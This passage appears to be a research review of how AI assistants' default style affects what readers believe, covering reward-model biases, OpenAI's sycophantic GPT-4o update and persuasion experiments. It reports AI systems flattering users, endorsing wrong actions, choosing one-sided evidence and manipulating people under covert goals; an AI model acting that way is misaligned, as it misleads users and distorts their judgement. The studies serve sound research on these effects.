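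With lists, by contrast, the reward models' choices differed from people's on only about 15% of the structure pairs, because people liked lists too. An assistant that answers in bullet points is using a format readers tend to choose, but the format may still affect what they believe.

The researchers then retrained the reward models with added pairs in which the exaggerated reply always lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The improvements were large for vagueness and jargon, and general performance barely changed. For structure and sycophancy, disagreement rose by about four or five points, because the reward models had not favoured those features more than people did and the retraining overcorrected them. The study covers only single English questions and has a modest sample of 100 pairs per feature, but its paired design supports causal conclusions that ordinary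 preference data cannot.

### The evidence for each part of the style

In a controlled test of *length*, reward models and LLM evaluators both disagreed substantially with human judgement on padded replies. Retraining reduced the reward models' disagreement by only 3.4 points, so the bias towards length seems hard to remove. But the 60.1% figure is far smaller than the one for lists, and it applies to padding. A longer reply with more information may deserve its higher score.

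The preference for flattery depends on who is judging. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the sycophantic reply about half the time. Reward models chose it slightly less often, but they favoured it on different questions and so disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. LLM evaluators chose it about 75–85% of the time, so a developer who replaces human annotators with an LLM evaluator could introduce a preference for flattery that the annotators did not have.

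The human result may also understate what happens in a real chat, because the judges read praise addressed to somebody else, for opinions such as "modern art is lazy". Users who click thumbs-up are rating praise addressed to them. Human preferences are more firmly linked to agreement than to praise. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Sharma and others that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

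Neither study includes a comparable paired test for *warmth*, but developers have openly chosen it. In *GPT‑5.1* (2025), OpenAI introduced a model that was "warmer by default" and explained that users wanted an assistant that was enjoyable to talk to. In a side-by-side example, a user asked for relaxation tips. GPT-5 began with "Here are a few simple, effective ways", while GPT-5.1 began with "I've got you, Ron". The new reply also used a different breathing exercise and suggested particular musicians. Even an update aimed at tone can change content, which makes it hard to compare two versions of a default on presentation alone.

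Anthropic has also written warmth into its training material. Lambert's *Lecture 13*, part of a course on RLHF, quotes a document used in Anthropic's supervised training that describes Claude as having "warmth and care for the humans it interacts with". The lecture also reproduces an account by Anthropic's Amanda Askell of an earlier method. The model invented questions relevant to a trait, answered them, and ranked its own answers by how well they fitted the trait, without any human comparisons. A warm default may therefore come from a sentence that a developer wrote rather than from annotators' preferences.

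The evidence is thinnest for confidence and hedging, which matter a great deal to a study of belief. Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues varied them. Vagueness is similar to hedging but not the same. "Magnesium probably lowers insomnia scores by a point or two" is hedged but specific, while "Magnesium supports healthy sleep" is vague but confident. The reward models' preference for vague replies could therefore lead to bland assertion as easily as to caution.

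Tests of other features can also vary hedging by accident. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, exercise "improves cardiovascular health" in the short reply, but people "may experience" the improvement in the padded one. A judge who preferred the short reply might have been responding to its confidence rather than its length.

OpenAI's product announcement *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) provides the clearest link between users and hedging. It promises fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing", and attributes the focus on tone and flow to user feedback. Fewer caveats would make the default sound more confident, but less declarative phrasing would have the opposite effect. The announcement includes no measurements of either effect, so a researcher who needs to know how confident a default sounds will have to measure it.

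### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update shows how these pressures can combine in a product. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wanted to improve the model's default personality and make it feel more intuitive. The company concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

In its longer account, OpenAI said the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

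An invented example shows how adding a signal could have this effect. Suppose the main signal lowers a flattering reply's score by 0.3 points and the thumbs signal raises it by 0.5. If the main signal has all the weight, flattery lowers the total score by 0.3, so training reduces it. If the thumbs signal has 40% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, flattery raises the total by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.02, so training increases it. With a weak penalty, even this small advantage can turn flattery into a habit.

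OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. The model did well on the standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off". In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it because of that result. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model, so a model that had learned to please its raters was likely to pass.

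This account is OpenAI's own early assessment of its failure. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report the separate effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the episode is weaker evidence about causes than the paired experiments. It is good evidence that users' approval can fail to reveal a sycophantic default. OpenAI has since committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and to letting personality problems block a release.

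### A default that keeps changing

OpenAI also concluded more generally that a single default could not suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. Fidji Simo repeated the point in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* when the company released GPT-5.1 with a wider choice of preset styles in November 2025. By then OpenAI had faced the opposite complaint. Lambert recounts that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so intensely that the company restored the old model to paying users within about a day. Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, whose study of model personalities appears below, describe complaints that GPT-5 seemed colder and more mechanical.

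The default has changed often since then. The following entries come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and, for May 5, from Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change to default replies |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, through a new system prompt |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone, with key information first |
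| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, less declarative phrasing |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| May 5 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer needless emoji and follow-up questions, less cluttered formatting |
| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy replies |

These six changes happened in little more than four months, and each of the three model names covers more than one style. A study that collected "ChatGPT's default replies" throughout that spring would have mixed several baselines. Even a date may not identify the version, because paying users could keep using GPT-5.3 Instant for three months after its successor was released.

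Several of the changes go against the preferences that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in reward models. For example, OpenAI cut length and bullet points, which those models score highly. A default style therefore depends both on preference training and on which of the resulting habits developers notice and remove. Lambert describes developers filtering phrases such as "Certainly" out of training data, and notes that small changes of personality often don't show up in public benchmarks. Developers are most likely to correct habits that annoy people, and a habit that shifts readers' beliefs without annoying them would attract fewer complaints.

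The changes have since gone beyond wording. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that new models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in everyday chats in August 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say that in October GPT-6 began using text, diagrams or interactive tools depending on the question. The default answer about magnesium might now include a chart of the trial results, in which case a plain-text control would differ from it in format as well as tone.

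### How similar the defaults are

*Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) found considerable agreement in the traits expressed by nine models from different developers, even though companies may make separate decisions about style. In each test, the researchers used a system prompt to give a model two traits from a list of 144 and tell it to adopt one without revealing which. Another model then read the reply and judged which trait it expressed. After 10,256 tests per model, the researchers ranked the traits using Elo, the system that rates chess players from their wins and losses.

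The models favoured traits such as systematic, methodical and analytical. The average correlation between two models' trait rankings was 0.76 across the 36 pairs, where 1 would mean that both models ranked all the traits in the same order. The correlation ranged from 0.64 for Qwen 3 and Trinity to 0.91 for the Claude and GPT models. The rankings were most similar at the top and differed most in the middle, for traits such as poetic, contemplative and playful.

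Krishna and colleagues attribute the convergence to similar training text, overlapping pools of annotators and similar safety constraints. If they are right, two companies' default styles are not independent baselines. Getting the same result with both shows that it isn't specific to one company's assistant, but any bias that both inherited from the same sources would remain in both baselines.

The same test shows how much later training can change a model's personality. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 probably share a base model, yet "patient" rose from 79th in GPT-4o to 17th in GPT-5.1, while "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th. "Structured" rose from ninth to first, which is consistent with annotators and reward models both favoring structure.

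All nine models ranked "sycophantic" among their 15 least favoured traits. The rankings show which trait a model adopts when an instruction offers it two, but ordinary users don't give that instruction. A model can avoid sycophancy when the trait is named and still flatter someone who asks an ordinary question about magnesium. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, every additional model leaned towards the user's initial preference.

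## Does the default style change what readers believe?

The magnesium example used an invented figure of 0.08 for how much more the default reply raised belief than the plain note did. Few experiments measure this effect for a real assistant by comparing its default reply with a plain version of the same content. Many change the content along with the wording, or compare two specially instructed chatbots, neither of which uses the default style. These experiments still give a fair idea of which features of the default style change readers' beliefs.

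### Confidence and length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to each read an AI model's explanations of its answers to 40 questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, while a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

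The researchers also recorded each model's confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter relative to the other letters. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations that the models wrote in their default style, with no instruction about tone or length. Steyvers and colleagues then compared readers with the models in two ways. One was *calibration error*, the average distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If readers give a batch of answers a 90% chance of being right and only 60% are right, the error for that batch is 0.30. Readers' error was much larger than the models' in all three cases. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, readers' error was about 0.29,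 even among people who thought they knew the subject well.

*Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Readers of default explanations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
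| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

The models had usable information about which answers were shaky, and very little of it reached the readers.

Readers mostly erred by trusting the answers too much, but the default style may not be the only cause. The researchers picked questions that spread the models' confidence evenly from low to high, so the models got only 50–63% of them right. A reader used to a chatbot that is usually right would have trusted these answers too much, whatever the explanations sounded like.

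The second experiment avoids this problem because it compares different wordings of answers to the same questions. Another 179 people read explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each came in a long version, a short version and a version of about nine words that gave only the answer and the expression of certainty. The median length of the long versions was 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

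Readers' confidence rose with each step up in expressed certainty, and the evidence for this was very strong with all three models. Readers also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare answer. But the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare answers, with moderate evidence that the two did not differ.

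This experiment held the answer fixed, but the rest of the content sometimes varied. In a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the long "not sure" explanation included a doubt about whether the carts move in the same direction, and the "sure" version left that doubt out. Longer explanations also contain more reasons, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of content. The bare answers are the cleanest test, because "I am sure that the answer is [A]" and "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" differ only in expressed confidence. The researchers assigned that confidence without regard to the model's own, so it was no evidence of whether A was right.

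### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching a model's wording to its confidence. They kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match, for example where "I am not sure" accompanied a low-confidence answer. Among these ratings, the calibration gap narrowed substantially for all three models, although readers' calibration error was generally still larger than the models'. The discrimination gap also narrowed.

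No participant used an assistant that worked this way. The result comes from discarding mismatched ratings, and people who had learned that the wording was reliable might respond to it more strongly. Better calibration also did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They usually lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time.

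The result implies that no single correction would make a default style a neutral baseline. Suppose readers give every default answer an 80% chance of being right, when the easy answers are right 95% of the time and the hard ones 50%. They then trust the easy answers 15 percentage points too little and the hard ones 30 points too much. A study that averaged over many questions could find a small effect of style and miss these large errors, because they can offset each other.

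The models in this experiment are old. How sure an assistant sounds by default depends on the model, so the sizes of the gaps need to be measured again for each new default. The findings about how people respond to "I am sure" are less affected by the models' age, because those responses depend mainly on people.

Two later experiments isolate confidence more strictly. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) had a model rewrite its replies with hedges or with phrases such as "undoubtedly", while keeping the content and level of detail the same. It used the model's default replies as the neutral condition because they contained no words such as "might" or "possibly". *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) swapped individual words and checked that length stayed the same, but its neutral condition used "likely" and "suggests". A default reply that states a claim flatly would count as neutral in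 the first experiment and as more confident than neutral in the second. If the claim is uncertain, that reply overstates it.

### Approval of what users did

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first audited 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They reported that the models affirmed users' actions more often than people did, by 50 percentage points. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the difference at 49 points and adds a third experiment. On open-ended requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models' replies about 87%.

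The Decoder recounts how someone hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human reply on Reddit explained that when a park has no bins, visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The advice figures cover only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action. The typical model did so for 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the remaining replies in other ways.

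The researchers also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases, the models judged that the poster was not in the wrong. The models could output only a verdict, without compliments or a warm tone, so the bias was entirely in the content.

The experiments with readers also varied content. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. Some read a lightly edited version of GPT-4o's reply. Others read a reply that blamed the poster, with the human answer's arguments rewritten in GPT-4o's style. The approving reply was close to a real default, but the disputes were chosen because the default reply to them was sycophantic.

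In the live experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. GPT-4o had instructions to treat each person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The approving chatbot was following instructions, but it endorsed users about as often as commercial assistants do.

The table shows the effect of approval relative to disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale. The middle row shows the experiment added for *Science*, which varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply.

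| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, 804 people | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI label, 801 people | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Live chat about a real conflict, 800 people | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

In the first and last experiments, participants also trusted the approving AI 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Higher trust does not necessarily change a decision, though. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a health experiment with 500 participants, warnings about the risks of AI lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale but made no detectable difference to participants' confidence in their decisions about relying on it. That study varied the warnings, not the wording of the replies.

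The conflict experiments compared approval with outright disapproval. They cannot show how much the default affected people compared with a neutral reply, because the disapproving AI may have produced much of the difference by making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. Adding one would not have been simple, since they also found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

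### Warmth and flattery with the content held fixed

One part of the 804-person experiment isolated the effect of presentation. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the intimate, casual tone of a close friend without changing its content, and showed these versions to some participants. The friendlier tone had no significant effect on whether participants felt in the right or on their willingness to repair the conflict. It did affect their trust in the AI's moral character, but the effect depended on whether the reply approved of the user.

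A non-significant result doesn't rule out a small effect. With about 400 people reading each style, a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations would reach significance only about 30% of the time. If beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1 had a standard deviation of 0.25, that difference would be a shift of 0.025. A shift of 0.08, as in the magnesium example, would be about a third of a standard deviation, which an experiment of this size would almost certainly detect. Warmth alone therefore probably doesn't move moral judgements that much, at least after a single reply.

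Research on political attitudes has found similar results. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people and four models. According to Iyer (2025) in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, a chatbot instructed to validate people's views made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher. A chatbot that challenged them reduced extremity by 2.28 points. GPT-4o in its default style, with no added instructions, did not significantly increase extremity.

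To find out what drove these effects, Rathje and colleagues separated validation from facts. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports a similar result for choices about money, fairness and forecasting. The share of arguments that supported the user's initial leaning was the best predictor of how the chat affected decisions, and flattery was the weakest. Flattery and validation also did not seem to make critical information easier to accept. These are correlations across conversations, so they are weaker evidence than a test that rewrites the style of a message and keeps its content fixed.

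Warmth might matter more when readers have no view of their own. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reviews earlier research in which warm and competent chatbots were better at persuading people to donate to charity, and warmth subtly nudged people to accept AI answers when they were very uncertain. Someone who knows nothing about magnesium is closer to that uncertainty than someone reflecting on a quarrel with a relative.

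People's own explanations do little to show whether the default style changes what they believe. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with chatbots, only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining their behaviour. Three said it increased their trust, and four saw it as a negative, including one who noted that the chatbot was often wrong despite its cheerfulness. But participants may not notice an influence, or may not think it worth reporting.

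### When the default selects the evidence

The default style can also affect belief through the evidence the assistant offers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studied this with a guessing game. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be right, and received another example from a chatbot.

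Suppose a player guesses that each number is two higher than the last, and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. Suppose the guessed rule allows 10 sequences in the game and the actual, broader rule allows 1,000. If the chatbot had picked at random from the sequences allowed by whichever rule was true, this one would be 100 times more likely under the guessed rule (1/10 against 1/1,000). A player who reasoned correctly from that assumption would multiply the odds on the guess by 100. But if the chatbot chose the sequence to fit the guess, it would have offered the same one under either rule, so the odds should not change.

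Batista and Griffiths prove in general that when examples depend on users' guesses in this way, and users treat them as independent evidence, the average belief across all users gets no closer to the truth. Each user still becomes surer of their own guess. This happens even when users are unbiased.

An experiment with 557 people tested the prediction using GPT-5.1. In the default condition, the chatbot had instructions for running the game but not for choosing examples.

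| Source of examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Instructed to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Instructed to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Users of the default chatbot found the rule no more often than users of a chatbot told to confirm their guesses. Batista and Griffiths call the two statistically equivalent, but their test allowed for a difference of up to 11.9 points, twice the default's success rate. The evidence for a gap between the default and random examples is much stronger. Another chatbot was told to validate people enthusiastically but given no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of its users found the rule, so the extra praise did not lower the success rate below the default's.

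This is an effect of content under the definitions used here, because an example is evidence. A plain rewrite of GPT-5.1's messages would keep the same one-sided examples and probably mislead people just as much. Comparing the default with a plain rewrite would not reveal the problem, and neither would using the default as the baseline.

### Whether readers allow for the default

Slanted advice can still inform people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports an experiment with 1,510 participants and 30 decision tasks. Its conditions included an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic version, and no chat. The ordinary chatbot had a system prompt designed to imitate ChatGPT, so it was a close copy of a default assistant. Before any chat, participants said which way they were leaning.

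Without a chat, the choices of people with opposite leanings were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, even though 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that such a chatbot would push people further apart. The ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot, which favoured the user's leaning in 77% of its considerations, had no detectable effect on the gap.

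The experiment did not include an impartial chatbot, so the effect of the default's own slant has to be estimated. Across tasks and treatments, each extra percentage point of supporting considerations was associated with about 0.011 standard deviations less narrowing of the gap. If the same relation held down to an even split, an impartial chatbot would have narrowed the gap by roughly another 0.13 standard deviations. This is a rough extrapolation from a correlation, and it concerns the choice of arguments more than their wording. Still, the estimate is not much smaller than the difference of 0.18 standard deviations between the ordinary and more sycophantic chatbots, which is all that a comparison with the default would measure.

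The paper attributes the narrowing to people knowing roughly how agreeable these systems are and discounting what they read. Someone who expects every idea to be called promising learns little from the word "promising", but may still learn something from the objections that follow. On this account, sycophancy distorts decisions only when it exceeds what users are used to, or when they don't expect it. This fits the finding that people who used AI tools at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did.

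Other evidence makes deliberate discounting seem unlikely. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased, and those who talked to the approving AI in the study by Cheng and colleagues often called it objective or fair. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots that differed in sycophancy, and the vast majority could not tell the response styles apart. People might still discount from habit, as they do with a friend who is always enthusiastic, even if they can't describe the style they are allowing for.

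The effect of a plain version may also depend on what its readers are used to. A ChatGPT user who normally gets a compliment and a hopeful closing line might take a plain note about a magnesium supplement as a sign that the supplement is not worth buying. In the work of Cheng and colleagues, some participants made the opposite inference and read "neutral" replies as approval, perhaps because they took the absence of criticism as consent. A researcher who strips the style from a default reply still has to test how readers interpret the result.

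## What do persuasion studies find when the default is the control?

A researcher who uses the default reply as the control doesn't have to write a plain version or find out how readers interpret it. But in three studies that each allow more than one comparison, the conclusions depend on which comparison is used.

### Two baselines for the same replies

Poungpeth and colleagues compared persuasive replies with both default replies and human writing. They took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit communities, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. They used one prompt to simulate a user in one of 15 styles, such as argumentative or anecdotal, and a separate prompt to generate the assistant's turns. In the default condition, they instructed the model only to write the next response an AI would make. In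 the persuasive condition, they instructed it to convince the user that its answer was correct.

Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the replies and the Reddit comments, choosing up to three techniques for each text from a list of 40. The table shows three of these techniques. A logical appeal argues step by step, framing puts a fact in a good or bad light, and reflective thinking prompts users to examine their own reasons. Some figures come from adding or subtracting the differences the researchers report.

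| Technique | Reddit comments | Default replies | Persuasive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 22.6% | 68.9% | 77.4% |
| Framing | 4.9% | 34.3% | 52.7% |
| Reflective thinking | 2.7% | 21.3% | 3.7% |

The persuasive prompt raised the use of logical appeals by only 8.4 points over the default, which looks like a modest increase in something the assistant already did. Persuasive replies used logical appeals about 55 points more often than the Reddit comments did, but default replies already used them 46 points more often.

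Whether persuasion appears to reduce invitations to reflect depends on the baseline. The persuasive prompt reduced them by 17.6 points compared with the default, and Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that models become more assertive when prompted to persuade. But persuasive replies still invited reflection about as often as the human comments did. The default replies may be unusual in how often they ask users what they think.

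The share of turns containing at least one technique is a useless measure when the default is the control. Almost every default turn already contained one, so even the most manipulative prompt could hardly have raised that share. Among the Reddit comments, the share was 63.4%.

The labels are also uncertain. Two experts independently labelled 53 AI replies. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.847 across all labels together but only 0.597 when every technique counted equally, which suggests the experts disagreed more about the rarer techniques. On 65 Reddit comments, both figures were above 0.9.

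Gemini had the opposite problem, scoring 98.1% for accuracy on AI replies but only 73.3% on comments. It may therefore have missed techniques in the human-written comments and exaggerated the gap between them and the AI replies. Its precision was about 60% on both, which suggests that it often listed techniques neither expert had named. These errors affect the comparison between default and persuasive replies less, because Gemini was labelling similar texts in both conditions.

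### How much of the gap length could explain

A long reply has more room for techniques than a short comment. Poungpeth and colleagues say their simulated assistant typically gives long responses but report no word counts, so we can only calculate how large the difference in length would have to be.

Suppose that every stretch of text as long as an average comment has a 22.6% chance of containing a logical appeal, whoever wrote it. If the stretches are independent, the chance that a reply k times as long contains at least one is

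> 1 − (1 − 0.226)^k

This reaches 68.9% when k is about 4.6. If comments averaged 50 words, replies would need to average 230 words, an ordinary length for a chatbot. The same ratio would raise the share of texts with any technique from 63.4% to 99%, so length alone could explain nearly all of both gaps.

Length could not explain the whole pattern, though. It would account for the differences in framing and reflective thinking only if the replies were more than eight times as long as the comments. Longer texts should also contain more compliments and more appeals to negative emotion, but compliments were about equally common in both sources, and appeals to negative emotion were 10.3 points more common in the comments. The limit of three labels per text complicates the calculation because it hides some techniques in long replies. Counting techniques per 100 words, or asking the models for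 replies as short as the comments, would better show how much length matters.

Even a fair count would not measure influence. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later found AI more persuasive, but in conversations where the task was to persuade. Neither result shows how much an ordinary reply influences its reader.

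### A null result against a persuasive default

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model with a bad persona would try to persuade people without being told to. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that they call the "base model", although it has had assistant training. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity for each of three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and strengthened that pattern while the model wrote.

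The test had 600 claims in six categories. For each claim, a simulated user expressed doubt, the model replied, and another model judged whether the reply tried to persuade the user to accept the claim.

Steering made little difference. Steering single layers of the model made attempts slightly less common in most categories. The main exception was the hallucinating persona, which raised the rate for conspiracy theories from 24% to 28%. Steering all layers slightly raised the rate in some categories and lowered it in others. A pattern taken directly from examples of persuasion did no better than the three personas.

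The steered models showed their intended traits, so the result suggests that an evil or sycophantic persona does not automatically lead to more attempts to persuade, at least in this model and at these steering strengths.

The unsteered model already attempted persuasion often, at a rate of 91% for benign facts and 78% for controversial claims, so the result does not show that the steered model rarely attempts persuasion. For benign facts, steering could have raised the rate by at most nine percentage points. This ceiling can't explain the result for conspiracy theories, where the rate had plenty of room to rise.

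The test counted only attempts to make the user accept the claim, so it could also miss influence against the claim. The simulated users all began with doubts, and a sycophantic model would tend to agree with those doubts. It might make a user more certain that the claim was false and still be counted as making no attempt to persuade.

The size of any change is also hard to judge. Chang and colleagues report no error bars, and if the categories were equal in size, the rise from 24% to 28% would represent four replies. No human readers took part, and the judge gave only a yes-or-no verdict, so a mild argument counted the same as a fierce one.

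The same control gave much clearer results when the researchers fine-tuned the model. Training on stereotypically evil replies raised the rate of attempts to persuade from 23% to 70% for conspiracy theories and from 0% to 82% for plainly harmful claims, but lowered it from 91% to 6% for benign facts. Training on factual arguments about harmless topics also raised the conspiracy rate, to 59%. Comparing the model before and after training is a sensible way to detect such changes, which a developer might cause by accident.

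But the rate of persuasion attempts can stay stable while the way the model argues changes. After the training on harmless topics, the rate on controversial claims went from 78% to 77%. In an example about abortion, though, the original model presented both sides, while the retrained one disagreed with the user and argued for its own position. Chang and colleagues say the original model's replies were typically balanced. That makes its 78% rate puzzling and raises doubts about what the judge counted as persuasion.

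### Static cards as the control

In their Gemini experiments, Akbulut and colleagues measured the effect on people but included no default condition. Even the model that wasn't instructed to use manipulative cues was given a covert goal, though it was also instructed not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

The table gives the public policy results as shares calculated from the published counts. A participant's view counted as stronger if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the nearer end of the scale, and as switched if it crossed the midpoint towards the side the cards or model favoured.

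| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| View became stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| View switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Both chat conditions beat the cards on the first three outcomes, but the differences in donations were not statistically significant. The two chat conditions did not differ significantly on any outcome, although manipulative cues were more than three times as common when the model was instructed to manipulate. Someone who compared the manipulative model only with the cards would conclude that it worked, and would miss that the instruction to manipulate had no detectable effect compared with the other chat.

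The difference in switching was about three points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −3 to +9, so an added effect is still possible. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less successful on average, while those that disparaged another group or sowed doubt about other sources of information were more successful. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to fear or guilt because someone is already resisting.

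Comparing the two chats also can't show the covert goal's effect, because both models had one. An ordinary assistant might have moved people almost as far, or hardly at all. Akbulut and colleagues did include a closer substitute for the default in a separate test with simulated participants: a version of the model whose only task was to help the person decide. Cues appeared in 1.9% of its replies, compared with 22.3% for the model with a covert goal and 64.5% for the model that was also instructed to manipulate.

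In that test, adding the covert goal multiplied the rate of cues by about 12, and then adding the instruction to manipulate roughly tripled it. A comparison that starts from the covert-goal condition leaves out the larger increase. The ratios may not hold for real people, since both steered models used cues far more often with simulated participants than with real ones. The test also didn't measure changes in belief.

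### What the cards confound

The cards were themselves persuasive. In the policy experiments, each participant saw six arguments for one side and none for the other. A British participant whose cards supported high-speed rail read about faster journeys, regional growth and lower pollution, but not about cost overruns. The comparison therefore measures how much more a chat moved people than one-sided cards did. Every group received slanted information, so the study can't separate the effect of the cards from changes that would have happened anyway.

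The chats were also interactive. Participants exchanged at least five messages with the model, which could answer their objections, while everyone assigned to a given side saw the same cards. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that conversations with two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a static 200-word message written by AI. A chatbot could therefore be more persuasive than the cards because it was interactive, even if its tone added nothing. It could also bring up facts that the cards left out.

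The cards' supposed source also differed by domain. The policy cards were presented as summaries of top search results, the finance cards as the views of market analysts, and the health cards as quotes from other users. This matters because Akbulut and colleagues compare results across the three domains. The next table shows how often participants' initial leanings became stronger with the cards and with the model instructed to manipulate.

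| Domain | Cards | Model told to manipulate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Public policy | 47% | 56% | 1.46 |
| Health | 58% | 59% | 1.04 |

Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health by odds ratio, but the order reverses when the measure is the share of people whose leanings became stronger. Most of the variation in the odds ratios comes from the cards, whose success rate ranged from 17% to 58%, while Gemini's ranged only from 49% to 59%. So the odds ratios alone can't show that Gemini is more manipulative about money than about health. The raw shares don't measure Gemini's effect either, because dividing money between two funds is a different task from rating a policy.

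The health results also show why it is useful to compare two versions of the same model. With the model that had only the covert goal, 50% of leanings became stronger. Adding the instruction to manipulate raised this to 59%, and raised the share of people who switched sides from 41% to 55%. Both differences were statistically significant. With the cards, 58% of leanings became stronger, so the instruction seems to have had no effect on this measure if the cards are the only baseline.

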